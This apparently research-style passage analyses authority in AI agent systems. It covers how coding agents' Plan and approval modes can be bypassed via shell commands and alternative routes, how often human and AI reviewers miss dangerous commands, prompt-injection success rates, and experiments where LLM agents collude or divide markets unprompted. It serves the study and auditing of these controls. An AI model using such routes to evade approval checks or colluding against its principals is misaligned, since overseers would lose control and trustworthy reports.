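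OpenCode's Plan mode stops the main agent from editing most files with the built-in editing tool, yet Plan and Build match on all 599 outcomes. In Plan mode, the agent can still change files through shell commands and hand work to other agents with the same access. Gemini's Plan mode does remove the shell, and the number of reachable outcomes falls from 552 to 76. An auditor who relied on the shared name would wrongly expect the two Plan modes to have similar effects.

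A single tool, which runs arbitrary commands, accounts for this contrast. Someone who has it can reach databases, networks, build systems and other services, so a product with few tools may still offer hundreds of outcomes. Counting the tools or reading their labels is therefore a poor way to estimate an agent's power.

Gemini's reviewer leaves the reachable outcomes unchanged and adds a participant to almost all of them. In Default mode, the average number of participants per outcome rises from 1.857 to 2.837. The increase is slightly less than one because 11 outcomes are complete before the software reaches the review step.

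The average can mislead when read by itself. Gemini averages 1.092 participants in Plan mode and 1.857 in Default mode, so Plan mode looks like the weaker control even though it is more restrictive. Its average is lower because only reachable outcomes are counted, and Plan mode eliminates most of the outcomes that needed the user's approval. Chen and colleagues therefore advise reading System Authority and Authority Separation together.

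### Duplicated and separated authority

Adding an agent to a system *duplicates* authority if the new agent can do what an existing one already does, without that agent's help (Chen and colleagues call this replication). It has the opposite effect, *separating* authority, if an outcome now needs the new agent as well as the old ones.

Suppose Rule 2 applies in the purchasing system and the operator adds a second buying agent with the same rights as B. A payment to x still needs three participants, so the new buyer scores 1/3 and everyone else stays at 1/3. If the operator instead adds a third reviewer whose approval is also necessary, a payment needs four participants and every score falls to 1/4.

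Reviewers can duplicate each other too. Under Rule 1, one approval is still enough, so a third reviewer does not make payments harder to complete but gives B another agent to get approval from. All the Principal Authority scores stay at 1/2, while B's Shapley–Shubik index rises from 2/3 to 3/4.

In the products that Chen and colleagues inspected, the agents that an assistant starts mostly duplicate its authority. A child assistant in Codex inherits its parent's permissions and approval settings and has the same score (0.764 in Ask and Auto, 1.000 in Full Access). In OpenCode, the Explore agent, whose role is to look through code, also has the same score as the main agent, 0.896, and can bring about all 537 reachable outcomes alone. Gemini's helpers vary more. Its Generalist matches the assistant wherever the shell is available, its Investigator scores 0.115 without review because it can only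 read and search, and its help agent scores 0.

A child agent can also hold a permission that its parent lacks. With the shell excluded from the comparison, one type of OpenCode agent could read a protected file that the main agent could read only with the user's approval. In such cases, a reader cannot infer what the whole configuration can do from a rule that governs the main agent.

A parent agent does not count as a participant in what its child agent later does, unless the outcome needs an action from the parent. This convention suits questions about power, but starting a child can also affect the quality of a review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the parent's instruction replaces the user's message inside the child, so a task the parent invented looks fully authorised. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, therefore has an AI reviewer check the work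 when the parent hands it over and again when the results come back. The reviewer can refuse the handover at the first check, but only attaches a warning at the second.

In Codex's Auto mode, an AI reviewer replaces the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the reviewer as a separate agent that approves or denies actions that would cross the boundary of the sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. This separates authority, and the reviewer's part in the 279 reviewed outcomes gives it a score of 0.233, the same as the user's in Ask mode. But the reviewer also duplicates authority, because it can run commands to inspect things. Chen and colleagues found 134 outcomes that it could bring about by itself, which raise its score to 0.457.

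Of these 134 outcomes, 104 involve reading. Most of the others change something, even though the reviewer runs under a profile labelled read-only. The label describes its access to files, and an agent that cannot write to files may still be able to alter a running program or a database it is already connected to. An auditor who treated the reviewer purely as a check would miss these powers.

### Checks on requests and limits on resources

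Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of control that a settings menu may present together. A check on requests inspects each command, then allows it, refuses it or asks for approval. A limit on resources, such as a sandbox, restricts what an allowed command can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the same division in Codex, where a sandbox limits what the agent can touch and an approval policy determines when it must stop and ask.

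The difference matters because agents could avoid some of the request checks in Codex and OpenCode. Chen and colleagues compared eight outcomes that involve deleting files, five inside the project's folder and three outside it. In Codex's Ask and Auto modes, a direct request for any of the eight needs approval. Once the assistant avoided that check, it could complete the five deletions inside the folder alone, but it still needed a reviewer for the other three because the sandbox blocked them. OpenCode has no sandbox, so an agent could complete all eight alone.

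Codex's Full Access mode blocks the direct form of these eight deletion requests, but the assistant can complete all of them by other means. A tester who sent only the direct command would wrongly conclude that nobody could delete the files.

Chen and colleagues reported these findings privately to OpenAI and to OpenCode's maintainers on 25 September 2026. As of early December, neither appears to have published a reply, and no other group appears to have published a replication. In OpenCode's *Security* policy, the maintainers describe the permission system as a feature that helps users stay aware of the agent's actions. They say it does not provide security isolation and advise anyone who needs isolation to run the product in a container. The user's score of 0 in both OpenCode modes is consistent with that description, since the prompts inform users but give them no control over any outcome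 on the list.

### What minimal sufficient coalitions leave out

A coalition in *AuthorityLens*, like a winning coalition in the workflow measures of Marino and colleagues, only needs to be able to bring about a result if nobody interferes, whereas an effectivity function requires that it can do so whatever the other agents do. The two tests pick out the same groups for a payment to x under Rules 1 and 2, because the other agents cannot stop a payment that has the approval it needs.

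They would differ if the rules changed slightly, so that one approval still released a payment but either reviewer could cancel it before the money left.

| | Rule 1 | Rule 1 with cancellation | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest groups that can pay x if nobody interferes | B and R1; B and R2 | B and R1; B and R2 | All three |
| Smallest groups that can force a payment to x | B and R1; B and R2 | All three | All three |
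| Single agents that can force a hold | B | B, R1, R2 | B, R1, R2 |
| Authority Separation for a payment to x | 2 | 2 | 3 |

With cancellation, the system has the same effectivity function as Rule 2 but the same *AuthorityLens* scores as Rule 1. The lower figure of 2 is a fair warning if R2 pays no attention, because B and R1 can then send money to a front company. If R2 is alert, it can stop them, and only the effectivity function includes that power.

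The three measures do not capture the power to prevent an outcome. Adding "hold the money" to the list of outcomes would not help. The purchasing system holds the money when nobody acts, so the smallest sufficient group is empty and no agent gets credit. When the operator replaces Rule 1 with Rule 2, R1 gains a veto over every payment, yet its Principal Authority falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Similarly, the user has no score in Codex's Full Access mode, although a user who is watching could presumably stop the program.

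An auditor can sometimes work out who can veto a payment from the minimal sufficient coalitions. If agents can hinder a payment only by withholding their contribution, a group can prevent it exactly when every minimal sufficient coalition includes at least one of the group's members. Under Rule 1, B can prevent the payment alone because it belongs to both coalitions, and the two reviewers can prevent it together. The method fails if agents can also cancel payments, because R1 can then stop a payment that B and R2 have arranged without R1. It also requires the coalitions for a single state, whereas H(x) combines coalitions from different states.

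An auditor can safely draw one inference from *AuthorityLens* about an effectivity function: a group that is insufficient for an outcome cannot force it. This holds provided the other agents always have the option of doing nothing, because a group that can force an outcome against all opposition can then also bring it about when the others are idle.

The measures also treat each outcome separately, so they can miss the combinations of capabilities that Spera warned about. For an assistant that can read customer records and send messages, the figures show whether it can do both in succession only if the list of outcomes includes "send the customer records outside the company".

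### Missed routes, weights and versions

Errors in the inspection bias some of the figures in a known direction. If Chen and colleagues overlooked a route, more groups are sufficient than they recorded. The true System Authority can then be higher than reported, but not lower, and the number of participants needed for a given reachable outcome can be lower, but not higher. An auditor can therefore treat "the assistant can do this alone" as established and "this needs a reviewer" as provisional.

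Routes that bypass review or approval are easy to miss. In Codex, the standard way to complete eight of the outcomes required a reviewer, but Chen and colleagues found another way that did not. In OpenCode, they found 12 outcomes for which an agent could avoid the approval that a direct request would trigger.

The average number of participants has no such bound, because a newly found route may reach an outcome that was previously unreachable. If Gemini's Plan mode had a hidden route by which the assistant and the user together could reach the other 523 outcomes, its average would rise from 1.092 to 1.885. Principal Authority can also rise or fall. A new route that lets the Codex assistant reach an outcome without the user raises the assistant's score and lowers the user's.

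The choice of outcomes matters more than these errors if an auditor cares about particular dangers. All 599 entries have equal weight, which Chen and colleagues describe as a convention for comparison, not a judgement about harm. Twenty-eight entries are text operations, such as counting the lines in a file or reversing the characters in a line. Only two concern business orders, the closest thing on the list to a purchase.

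The main finding about Codex, that Full Access barely changes what is reachable, depends on this list of outcomes and the weights assigned to them. Two outcomes are reachable only in Full Access: changing a password and activating a group membership, both through a session that is already open. If an auditor gave these two half of the total weight because they affect who can use the computer, System Authority would rise from about 0.5 in Ask mode to 1 in Full Access.

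Each entry also assumes a particular starting situation. If a stored credential already gives access to a service, using it adds no participant, even though somebody must have supplied the credential earlier. The Gemini tests assumed a trusted project with no custom policies and no remembered approvals, and many real installations probably differ. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either switched off permission checks at some point or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. Similar choices in Codex or Gemini CLI would remove the user from coalitions that include them in the published figures.

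The figures also describe particular versions, whose source code Chen and colleagues obtained in August 2026. These products change quickly. OpenAI, for example, released a new version of Codex's AI reviewer around the end of July. Even within one version, the reviewer can behave differently in the same mode, because companies can replace part of the policy it applies and individual users can write their own, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation. Authority Separation would be the same under a strict policy as under a lax one.

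The inspection shows that researchers with the source code can list minimal sufficient coalitions for hundreds of outcomes. However, each configuration serves one user, whose assistant, child agents and AI reviewer all work on that user's tasks, so the inspection did not test a system in which the participants answer to different organisations.

### How much a required reviewer adds

Chen and colleagues count every required reviewer as one full participant, regardless of how carefully it reviews or whether it tends to make the same mistakes as the others. They acknowledge this and note that human users accept most permission prompts, citing Anthropic's account of Claude Code, which put the share at 93%. Anthropic later reported 97%. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's AI reviewer approves around 99% of the requests that reach it.

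A high approval rate is harmless if nearly all the requests are safe, so a better measure of reviewers is how often they stop a dangerous one. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a trial environment and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's AI reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic found that it did less well on a small set of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, missing 17% of them.

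The study of testers also suggests that two reviewers may not amount to two independent checks. The AI reviewer missed 116 of the 1,053 commands. The humans caught 6 of those (about 5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that the AI reviewer caught (about 15%). Requiring both approvals would have reduced misses from 116 to 110. Gemini's Default mode with review requires both human and AI approval for 473 outcomes, and *AuthorityLens* counts the second approval as a whole extra participant. Gemini's reviewer is a different model and might complement its users better, but the measure would not show whether it does.

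Required participation seems to matter in practice. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, the firm Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that coding agents would read. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded in Full Access mode and 5.83% succeeded with the AI reviewer on. A lower rate with the reviewer on is what one would expect if many harmful actions then need two participants instead of one.

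However, the number of participants does not show which of two products is riskier. In the same test, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so an assistant acting alone resisted attacks better than one with a reviewer. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and paid for the test, and the two sets of figures come from different models. Still, the comparison illustrates a general difference between power and behaviour. *AuthorityLens* identifies what an assistant could do if it tried or if an attacker took control of it, but the likelihood of either depends on the model.

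## Experiments on whether AI agents act as coalitions

Under Rule 1, which requires one approval, B and R1 can together force a payment to the front company x. They will do so only if both come to want the payment, each expects the other's help, and they agree on a plan and carry it out. An effectivity function describes what they have the power to force, but none of these steps. Several experiments in 2026 studied the steps directly, mostly by giving AI agents a chance to gain as a group at someone else's expense.

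### Cooperative tasks with a private channel

*Colosseum* gives its agents *distributed constraint optimisation problems*. Each agent controls some variables and picks a value for each from a finite list. A joint objective adds up scores for the combinations of values, and the agents share the task of maximising the total. The variables and their results make up a game form, and the objective specifies the preferences that the designer wants every agent to have.

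In one task, modelled on the issue tracker Jira, each agent claims at most one software job. The score rises with the number and priority of the jobs claimed, and falls with the cost of the work and with every duplicate claim. Each agent's skills and free hours are private, so the agents exchange messages before choosing. The other two tasks are scheduling meetings and moving patients and supplies through hospitals.

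A coalition's secondary aim enters as a second objective. If Fₙ is the joint objective and F꜀ is the coalition's own, a member acts as if it were maximising

F(x) = (1 − λ) Fₙ(x) + λ F꜀(x),

where x is the combination of everyone's choices. A loyal agent has λ = 0, and an agent with λ = 1 ignores the shared task. The agents never calculate this sum. The researchers vary λ through instructions, such as telling two agents to maximise their combined reward, and then estimate from the agents' behaviour how far they followed the second aim.

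The *overall regret* measures the damage to the shared task. It is the best achievable value of Fₙ minus the value the agents reached. Each agent's own regret is the most it could have gained by changing its choice while the others kept theirs. *Coalition advantage* is the outsiders' average regret minus the members' average regret. If two members have regrets of 0 and 1, and four outsiders have regrets of 2, 3, 3 and 4, the advantage is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. A language model also reads the messages and scores them for collusion from 0 to 5.

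The main experiment tested 19 models, each in ten random set-ups. In the control runs, all the agents shared one public channel. In the other runs, two randomly chosen agents also had a private channel, and in some of these runs the two were told to maximise their combined reward.

| Change from the control runs | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
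| Models whose collusion score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Eleven of 19 models is close to the number expected by chance if the private channel had no effect. Averaged over all the models, the channel raised coalition advantage by 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the data do not establish a gain. The channel did raise the collusion score by 0.51 (0.35 to 0.71), a small change on a scale where 2 stands for "mild coordination that could be normal cooperation". In one private message, an agent tells its partner which job it is claiming and suggests they avoid duplicates, which a loyal agent might also do. The paper's summary describes most models as having a propensity to collude, a stronger claim than these averages support.

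The researchers then ran one model, GPT-4.1-mini, in 50 set-ups and found that advantage rose by 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30). They had picked this model because it already showed a large effect, and they treat the result as exploratory. The design also cannot separate the effect of the channel's secrecy from the effect of giving two agents more opportunity to talk.

### What agents plan and what they do

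Agents told to collude did not always succeed. *Colosseum* calls it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude in their messages but then often choose ordinary actions. One example is a pair of Kimi-K2-Instruct agents in the Jira task. To test whether other agents were taking the best jobs first, the researchers let the pair choose before everyone else. The pair still gained little, although better choices were available.

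Among the 19 models, those with more collusive messages did not gain more. The correlation between the two changes was −0.24 without the instruction and −0.14 with it, and neither differs reliably from zero. An auditor who read only the messages would therefore suspect different models from one who looked only at the results.

Clumsy tactics explain some of the failures. When colluding agents claimed authority over the others, their own regret sometimes rose to 2.65 times its previous level, because both went after the same job. Telling the agents to deceive and manipulate also produced less advantage than simply telling them to maximise the pair's reward.

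Other coalitions failed because they lacked power. In the hospital task, one agent, the provisioner, controls shared supplies, while each department manages only its own queue. The researchers told some coalitions to damage the joint result even if doing so hurt their own results. On a scale from 0 to 1, coalitions that included the provisioner raised overall regret to between 0.16 and 0.30. Coalitions of departments raised it to between 0.13 and 0.20 with GPT models and to only 0.07 with Kimi. An auditor could have identified the provisioner's power from the rules before any agent ran.

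Two countermeasures worked in small tests. A monitor that read the private channel and posted its findings publicly cut the average coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42 over 40 paired runs. In the meeting task, giving every agent a reliable record of one member's availability reduced acceptance of false claims about that member from 8 cases in 40 to none.

These experiments are most informative about agents with known aims. In some runs, the researchers assigned the aim by instruction. In the others, they gave no such instruction and inferred the models' dispositions from behaviour. The weak results in those runs therefore apply to agents whose owners gave them honest instructions, not to an agent whose owner has told it to favour x. The researchers also knew which two agents shared the channel, whereas the auditor of a shared system would not know which coalition to measure.

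### How the question changes the coalition

In *Colosseum* the researchers picked the coalition, whereas *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) let six agents form their own groups to answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logic. Two agents ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. In each round one agent could join another group or leave to work alone. An episode ended when no agent wanted to move, or after 30 rounds.

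A grouping is *Nash-stable* if no single agent would rather be elsewhere. This covers only individual moves, whereas the core also covers agents that move together. The study ran 400 episodes under each of six conditions.

| How agents chose their group | Nash-stable groupings | Same answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 28.3% | – |
| Rule of joining the group with the highest immediate share | 52.1% | 71% |
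| Direct question | 41.8% | 64% |
| Question with step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 74% |
| Several lines of reasoning and a majority vote | 62.7% | 79% |
| Structured questions about the groups | 73.2% | 86% |

The structured questions asked each agent to compare the members' abilities, look for gaps and overlaps, and estimate each group's performance and coordination costs before stating a preference. The improvement over the direct question was 0.68 standard deviations, a medium to large effect.

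It is less clear which deviations the stable groupings could withstand. Guo and colleagues assigned each group S a value, the average of its members' best scores in the three skills minus a coordination penalty of 0.15 × |S|^1.3, and divided that value equally among the members. With the scores they publish, every agent gets at least 0.51 by working alone, and no group of two or more gives any member more than 0.20. The only stable arrangement under this formula is therefore for all six agents to work alone. Yet in one episode that the paper presents as a success, a lone agent joined two others because their skills complemented its own.

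The discrepancy arises because the researchers checked stability by asking the agents what they preferred. The 73.2% therefore measures how often groupings were stable under the agents' stated preferences, which did not have to match the assigned values. With the same models and assigned values, changing the wording of the question raised the share of stable groupings from 41.8% to 73.2%. An auditor who asked agents for their preferences and computed the core from the answers might therefore get a different core from a different questionnaire.

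### Collusion in simulated markets

Agents can also act as a coalition without exchanging messages. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with two firms and two products. A language model ran each firm and decided in every round how much of each product to make. The price of a product fell as its total quantity rose, so both firms could profit if each concentrated on one product and left the other to its rival.

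The researchers scored each run from 0 to 4 by comparing the firms' specialisation and each market's concentration with their levels in a competitive equilibrium. For example, a run counts as severe if specialisation exceeds its equilibrium level by more than 150%. They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs, with 90 runs under each condition.

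| Condition | Runs with severe collusion | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No rule against collusion | 50.0% | 3.10 |
| A written ban in each agent's instructions | 44.4% | 3.02 |
| Published penalties that software enforced | 5.6% | 1.82 |

The penalties rose from a warning to fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and then to suspension from the market. They lowered the average score by 1.28 standard deviations compared with no rule. The written ban made no reliable difference, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with the ban than without it (3.60 against 2.93).

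The written ban does not change the firms' powers, because every combination of quantities still has the same result. Enforced penalties change those results, and a suspended firm cannot produce at all. An auditor examining the firms' powers would therefore treat the written ban as equivalent to no rule, which would have predicted behaviour well in this market.

The fall to 5.6% may overstate the benefit of the penalties. The software fined firms for specialisation and concentration, the two quantities that make up the score, so the agents may have learned to avoid the pattern that drew fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage this kind of gaming. The software also intervened in 81 of the 90 runs, so the penalties usually took effect after the agents had started to divide the market.

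*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) studies three types of intervention against high prices: new instructions, expected damages, and an additional active seller. The additional seller changes coalitional power most directly, because two sellers that could jointly keep every price in the market high can no longer do so once a third sets its own price.

A seller's technical choices can affect prices as much as its instructions do. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), agents often recognised that high prices would be profitable, but how sellers deployed them affected whether those prices lasted. When copies of one deployment competed with each other, prices fell to roughly the equilibrium level, while copies of another could keep prices above it. The paper concludes that audits must cover more than the prompts and the underlying models.

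Differences between the sellers can also break up collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) models sellers that differ in patience, meaning the weight δ that a seller gives to the next round's profit compared with this round's. Some invented figures show how patience matters. Suppose a seller earns 10 per round while both keep prices high, 16 per round if it undercuts an unsuspecting rival, and 4 per round after the rival retaliates. If the rival notices after one round, keeping the price high is worthwhile when

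10/(1 − δ) ≥ 16 + 4δ/(1 − δ),

which gives δ ≥ 0.5. If one seller has δ = 0.8 and the other δ = 0.4, the less patient one undercuts and the arrangement collapses. If the rival has poor market data and needs two rounds to notice, the condition becomes δ ≥ 0.71, so collusion requires more patience.

Using models from different companies does not seem enough to produce this effect. In the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the mixed pairs averaged 3.2 without a rule, and the identical pairs averaged 3.0.

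The researchers in that experiment gave the agents the aim of making a profit and left open whether they would collude to do it. Half of the runs without a rule ended in severe collusion that nobody had asked for. Auditors should therefore treat an innocent-looking aim in an agent's instructions as only weak evidence that the agent will not join a coalition. The experiment does not show how agents with other aims would behave.

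### Looking for coalitions inside the models

An auditor who could detect a coalition as it formed would not need to know the agents' aims beforehand. In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) look for coalitions in the agents' *hidden states*, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes an input.

Their method first estimates, for every pair of agents, how much one agent's hidden state reveals about the other's. This is the *mutual information*,

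I(i, j) = H(i) + H(j) − H(i, j),

where H(i) is the uncertainty about agent i's state and H(i, j) is the uncertainty about both states together. The method then treats these figures as the strengths of links between agents and looks for the division into groups A and B that makes

cut(A, B)/vol(A) + cut(A, B)/vol(B)

as small as possible. Here cut(A, B) is the total strength of the links between the groups, and vol(A) adds up the strengths of all the links that each member of A has. A standard approximation finds a good division quickly, and the analyst can repeat the procedure within each group.

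The researchers trained 12 small networks in three groups of four, with rewards that favoured matching actions within each group and within pairs inside it. The method separated the groups cleanly in four of five training runs and found all six pairs in every run. When two networks swapped groups after 10,000 of 25,000 training episodes, the method found the new groups in all five runs, although the average reward had returned to its old level and did not reveal the change.

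In a control experiment, each network learned separately to copy its group's fixed rule. Members of a group then agreed 98.4% of the time without influencing each other. Two standard methods that cluster agents by their actions reported three coalitions that did not exist. The method of Berg and colleagues found no meaningful boundary as long as every agent received a different input.

However, the false groups also appeared in the hidden states when the agents received identical inputs. This casts some doubt on the first result, because the members of each rewarded group also received a shared signal indicating the group's target. The method may have detected that signal instead of agents that had adapted to each other. Agents in the purchasing system all process the same orders, so an auditor would face the same difficulty.

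The test with a language model was further from a real deployment. One small model, Qwen3-0.6B, read sentences about Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, and its hidden states at the four names stood in for four agents. The method recovered the described teams in all five sets of 200 prompts, compared with one of five when the text described a single team. But when the text called Alice and Bob a team while describing Alice as working closely with Carol, the method followed the team label. An auditor looking for collusion would want it to follow the working relationship instead, since colluding agents are unlikely to be labeled as a team.

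The researchers created every coalition in these tests themselves, through rewards or the text. Even a perfect version of the method would show which agents are linked but not their goals, so it could not distinguish collusion from good teamwork. The method also needs access to every agent's hidden states, which organisations sharing a system may not want to give each other.

### Placing audits according to coalitions' powers

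An auditor that cannot tell which coalitions will form can try to make silence or collusion unprofitable for all of them. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game*. Each task has several witnesses, and any witness can stop it by reporting. The team earns a benefit for every completed task, including unsafe ones, so when a witness reports a task, the whole team loses the benefit from it. An auditor checks agents at random and fines those that stayed silent about unsafe work.

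The powers in this game are simple. A coalition can force a task to go through exactly when it contains all the witnesses, and a single witness can force it to stop. If the members of coalition T stay silent while everyone else reports, the team's reward is

U(T) = (sum of the benefits of tasks whose witnesses all belong to T) − (sum of the members' expected costs of silence).

*Coalition audits* allocate a fixed budget using the ratio of each coalition's total expected cost of silence to the benefit of the tasks it can complete. The auditor places the audits so that the smallest ratio across coalitions is as large as possible. *Uniform audits* check all agents with equal probability.

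In the main comparison of audit methods, the agents were small neural networks that had already learned to stay silent. The experiment used 24 patterns of witnesses with eight training runs each, and every method had the same budget. A run counted as successful if fewer than 1% of unsafe tasks and at least 90% of legitimate tasks went through.

| Where the audits go | Unsafe tasks completed | Successful runs |
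|---|---|---|
| Uniform audits | 99.98% | 0 of 192 |
| Coalition audits | 99.62% | 0 of 192 |
| Coalition audits, spread as evenly as the best ratio allows | 99.98% | 0 of 192 |
| Coalition audits, with ties settled by the order of learning | 58.02% | 26 of 192 |
| Audits designed around the order of learning | 57.41% | 22 of 192 |

Coalition audits, which covered every coalition's possible gain, did hardly better than uniform audits, which checked everyone equally. Their advantage was larger on an earlier set of 24 patterns, where 88.20% of unsafe tasks were completed under coalition audits, compared with 99.95% under uniform audits. With eight times the budget, coalition audits succeeded in all 48 runs and uniform audits in 41.

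A case with one task shows why the order of learning matters. Suppose the task brings a benefit of 1 and has two witnesses, and the expected costs of silence add up to 1.3. If both stay silent, the team's reward is 1 − 1.3 = −0.3, so it would do better if both reported. If the costs are divided equally, each witness's silence adds 1 to the team's reward and costs only 0.65 while the other is silent, so neither learns to report. If the costs are 1.2 and 0.1 instead, the first witness learns to report whether or not the second does. The task then never goes through, so the second witness's silence brings no benefit and it learns to report too. The pair's ratio is 1.3 in both cases, so a coalition audit rates the two divisions equally, even though only the second leads both witnesses to report.

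The problem disappears if the agents act as one. In another experiment, a single shared network controlled all the agents. None of 48 runs succeeded when each agent drew its action separately, but all 48 succeeded when the agents followed the same random draw. In the example above, if both witnesses stay silent with probability p, separate draws give an expected reward of p² − 1.3p. This still rises as p approaches 1, so a silent team that starts to report is pushed back towards silence. With a common draw the expected reward is p − 1.3p = −0.3p, and any move towards reporting raises it.

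Coalition audits therefore assume that agents will find the action that is best for them jointly, while audits designed around the order of learning assume that agents adjust separately and gradually. Casheekar and Tangirala also found that mistakes about power increased the completion of unsafe tasks, from 51.20% to 66.45% when the auditor had the wrong witnesses for 10% of the tasks.

The experimenters assigned the reward, and the auditor knew the largest benefit each task could bring. When the agents' preferences are unknown, an auditor can still list each task's witnesses but cannot tell how much they value its completion. That value can exceed the face value of a payment, because an agent may care about something the payment makes possible later.

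### Rare collusion and changing models

These experiments can be read as evidence that auditing every possible coalition is too strict. A private channel gave loyal agents in *Colosseum* no clear gain on average, colluding agents often bungled their plans, and differences in patience or data can undo a price agreement. Protecting against unlikely coalitions also has drawbacks, such as the veto that Rule 2 gives each reviewer.

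But the signs of collusion were weak only when the agents had harmless aims. In *Colosseum*, adding one instruction raised the number of models whose messages were clearly more collusive from 2 to 15, and in half of the runs that had no rule, agents with a profit motive severely divided the market. A low rate of collusion in such tests is evidence about agents with the tested aims, but the auditor of a shared system does not know which aims its agents have.

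The tests are also too small to establish the rates that matter for some decisions. Suppose a fraudulent payment costs $50,000 and a second approval costs $5 per payment. If the second approval always stops the fraud, it is worth having when collusion would affect more than one payment in 10,000. An experiment with 90 runs and no collusion would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3.3%. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without collusion, and the result would hold only for the models, instructions and deployment in the test.

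Those conditions change often. An organisation can replace its agent's model or rewrite its instructions without telling the others, and the earlier rate no longer applies. The list of powers stays correct as long as the rules and access rights stay the same. The inspection of coding agents showed that software updates change those too, but an auditor can recompute the list from the new rules without guessing the agents' goals.

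This favours a worst-case audit of power for irreversible payments and for systems whose owners can freely change their agents. For small, reversible purchases, an operator can reasonably keep Rule 1, measure how often the agents collude, and measure again whenever a model or its instructions change.

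## Reports and guidance on shared deployments

An auditor needs current facts about a shared system to recompute its list of powers when the system changes. A company that runs every agent can look those facts up in its own records. When several organisations share a system, each has only some of the facts, and some facts may not be recorded anywhere. The table lists what the auditor needs, using the purchasing system as an example.

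| Input | In the purchasing system | Possible error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who the agents are | B, R1 and R2 | The auditor overlooks a third reviewer whose approval also releases payments |
| What each agent can do, and with what result | B proposes, the reviewers approve or refuse, and one approval is enough | The auditor overlooks R2's ability to cancel an approved payment |
| Which outcomes matter | Pay x, pay y, hold | If x and y count as one outcome, the list does not show who can choose the vendor |
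| Which agents share an owner or a model | B and R1 may have the same owner | One organisation can pay x without outside help |
| Which rules apply when agents join or leave | R2 may go offline under Rule 2 | The software may start to release payments on R1's approval alone |

Four documents help show how much of this information exists. The most detailed, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), is a framework that researchers at the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department. It draws on published research and on conversations with marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and startups. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, presents 13 case studies: three historical examples, seven results from earlier research and three new experiments. Anthropic's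 *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with agents running on the company's own models. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes a protocol for agents that serve different people or organisations and work on the same files or plans.

Most of this evidence comes from experiments and proposals because shared deployments are still uncommon. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that organisations rarely connected their agents on purpose, even internally. Agents were more likely to meet by accident in a shared document, calendar or codebase. Deals between organisations often still have a human on one side. For example, the company Pactum runs agents that negotiate with human suppliers for Walmart.

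### Identities and permissions

Two running copies of the same agent can act at the same time, so an auditor needs a separate identity for each. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running copy its own identifier, linked to an accountable owner. Mature technology for this exists within a single organisation, but agents may still share an account or use an employee's credentials. If B and R1 shared an account, the log would show one agent instead of two. The problem is harder on the open internet because no widely trusted body issues identities to agents.

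The MPAC protocol shows what a shared register could contain. An agent must introduce itself before it sends any other message, and two of the three security settings also require credentials. A program called the coordinator then grants each agent a role. These roles matter for an audit because only an owner or arbiter can settle a dispute before someone escalates it, and an agent cannot appoint itself arbiter.

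The protocol's information about actions is less complete. Each agent declares which resources it plans to change, and the coordinator looks for overlaps between these plans. An audit of powers needs a list of everything an agent *could* change, including files it has never declared. Each organisation keeps those permissions in its own access records. Reid and colleagues point out that, by default, neither organisation can inspect the design, settings or current state of the other's agents.

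### Outcomes, owners and models

The parties also need to describe outcomes in the same way. Reid and colleagues warn that two organisations may both use a field called "authorised" but mean different things by it. If R1 marks a payment "authorised" once it has checked that the vendor exists, but the software treats the word as permission to pay, R1 has a power its owner never intended to give it. The framework recommends that participants define such terms in a written agreement.

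Nobody can list everything that general-purpose agents might do. According to Reid and colleagues, many agents never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors will not approve activities that nobody can list in advance. An effectivity audit requires less because the auditor can group many activities under one result, such as "customer data leaves the company", though someone still has to identify each result that matters.

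Agents with one owner can act on one plan, so the auditor should calculate what they can force together. Sharing only a model gives agents no additional powers, but makes them more likely to make the same mistake. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents running on the same model independently chose the same name for a branch of their code. If R1 and R2 run on one model, Rule 2 still requires two approvals, but a forged invoice that deceives R1 will probably deceive R2 too.

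An organisation usually cannot tell which models its partners use unless an agreement requires them to say. Hammond and colleagues suggest "ecosystem graphs", which record how datasets, models and products depend on one another. These could supply the missing information about models, but they would not show who controls each running agent.

### Agents that join or leave

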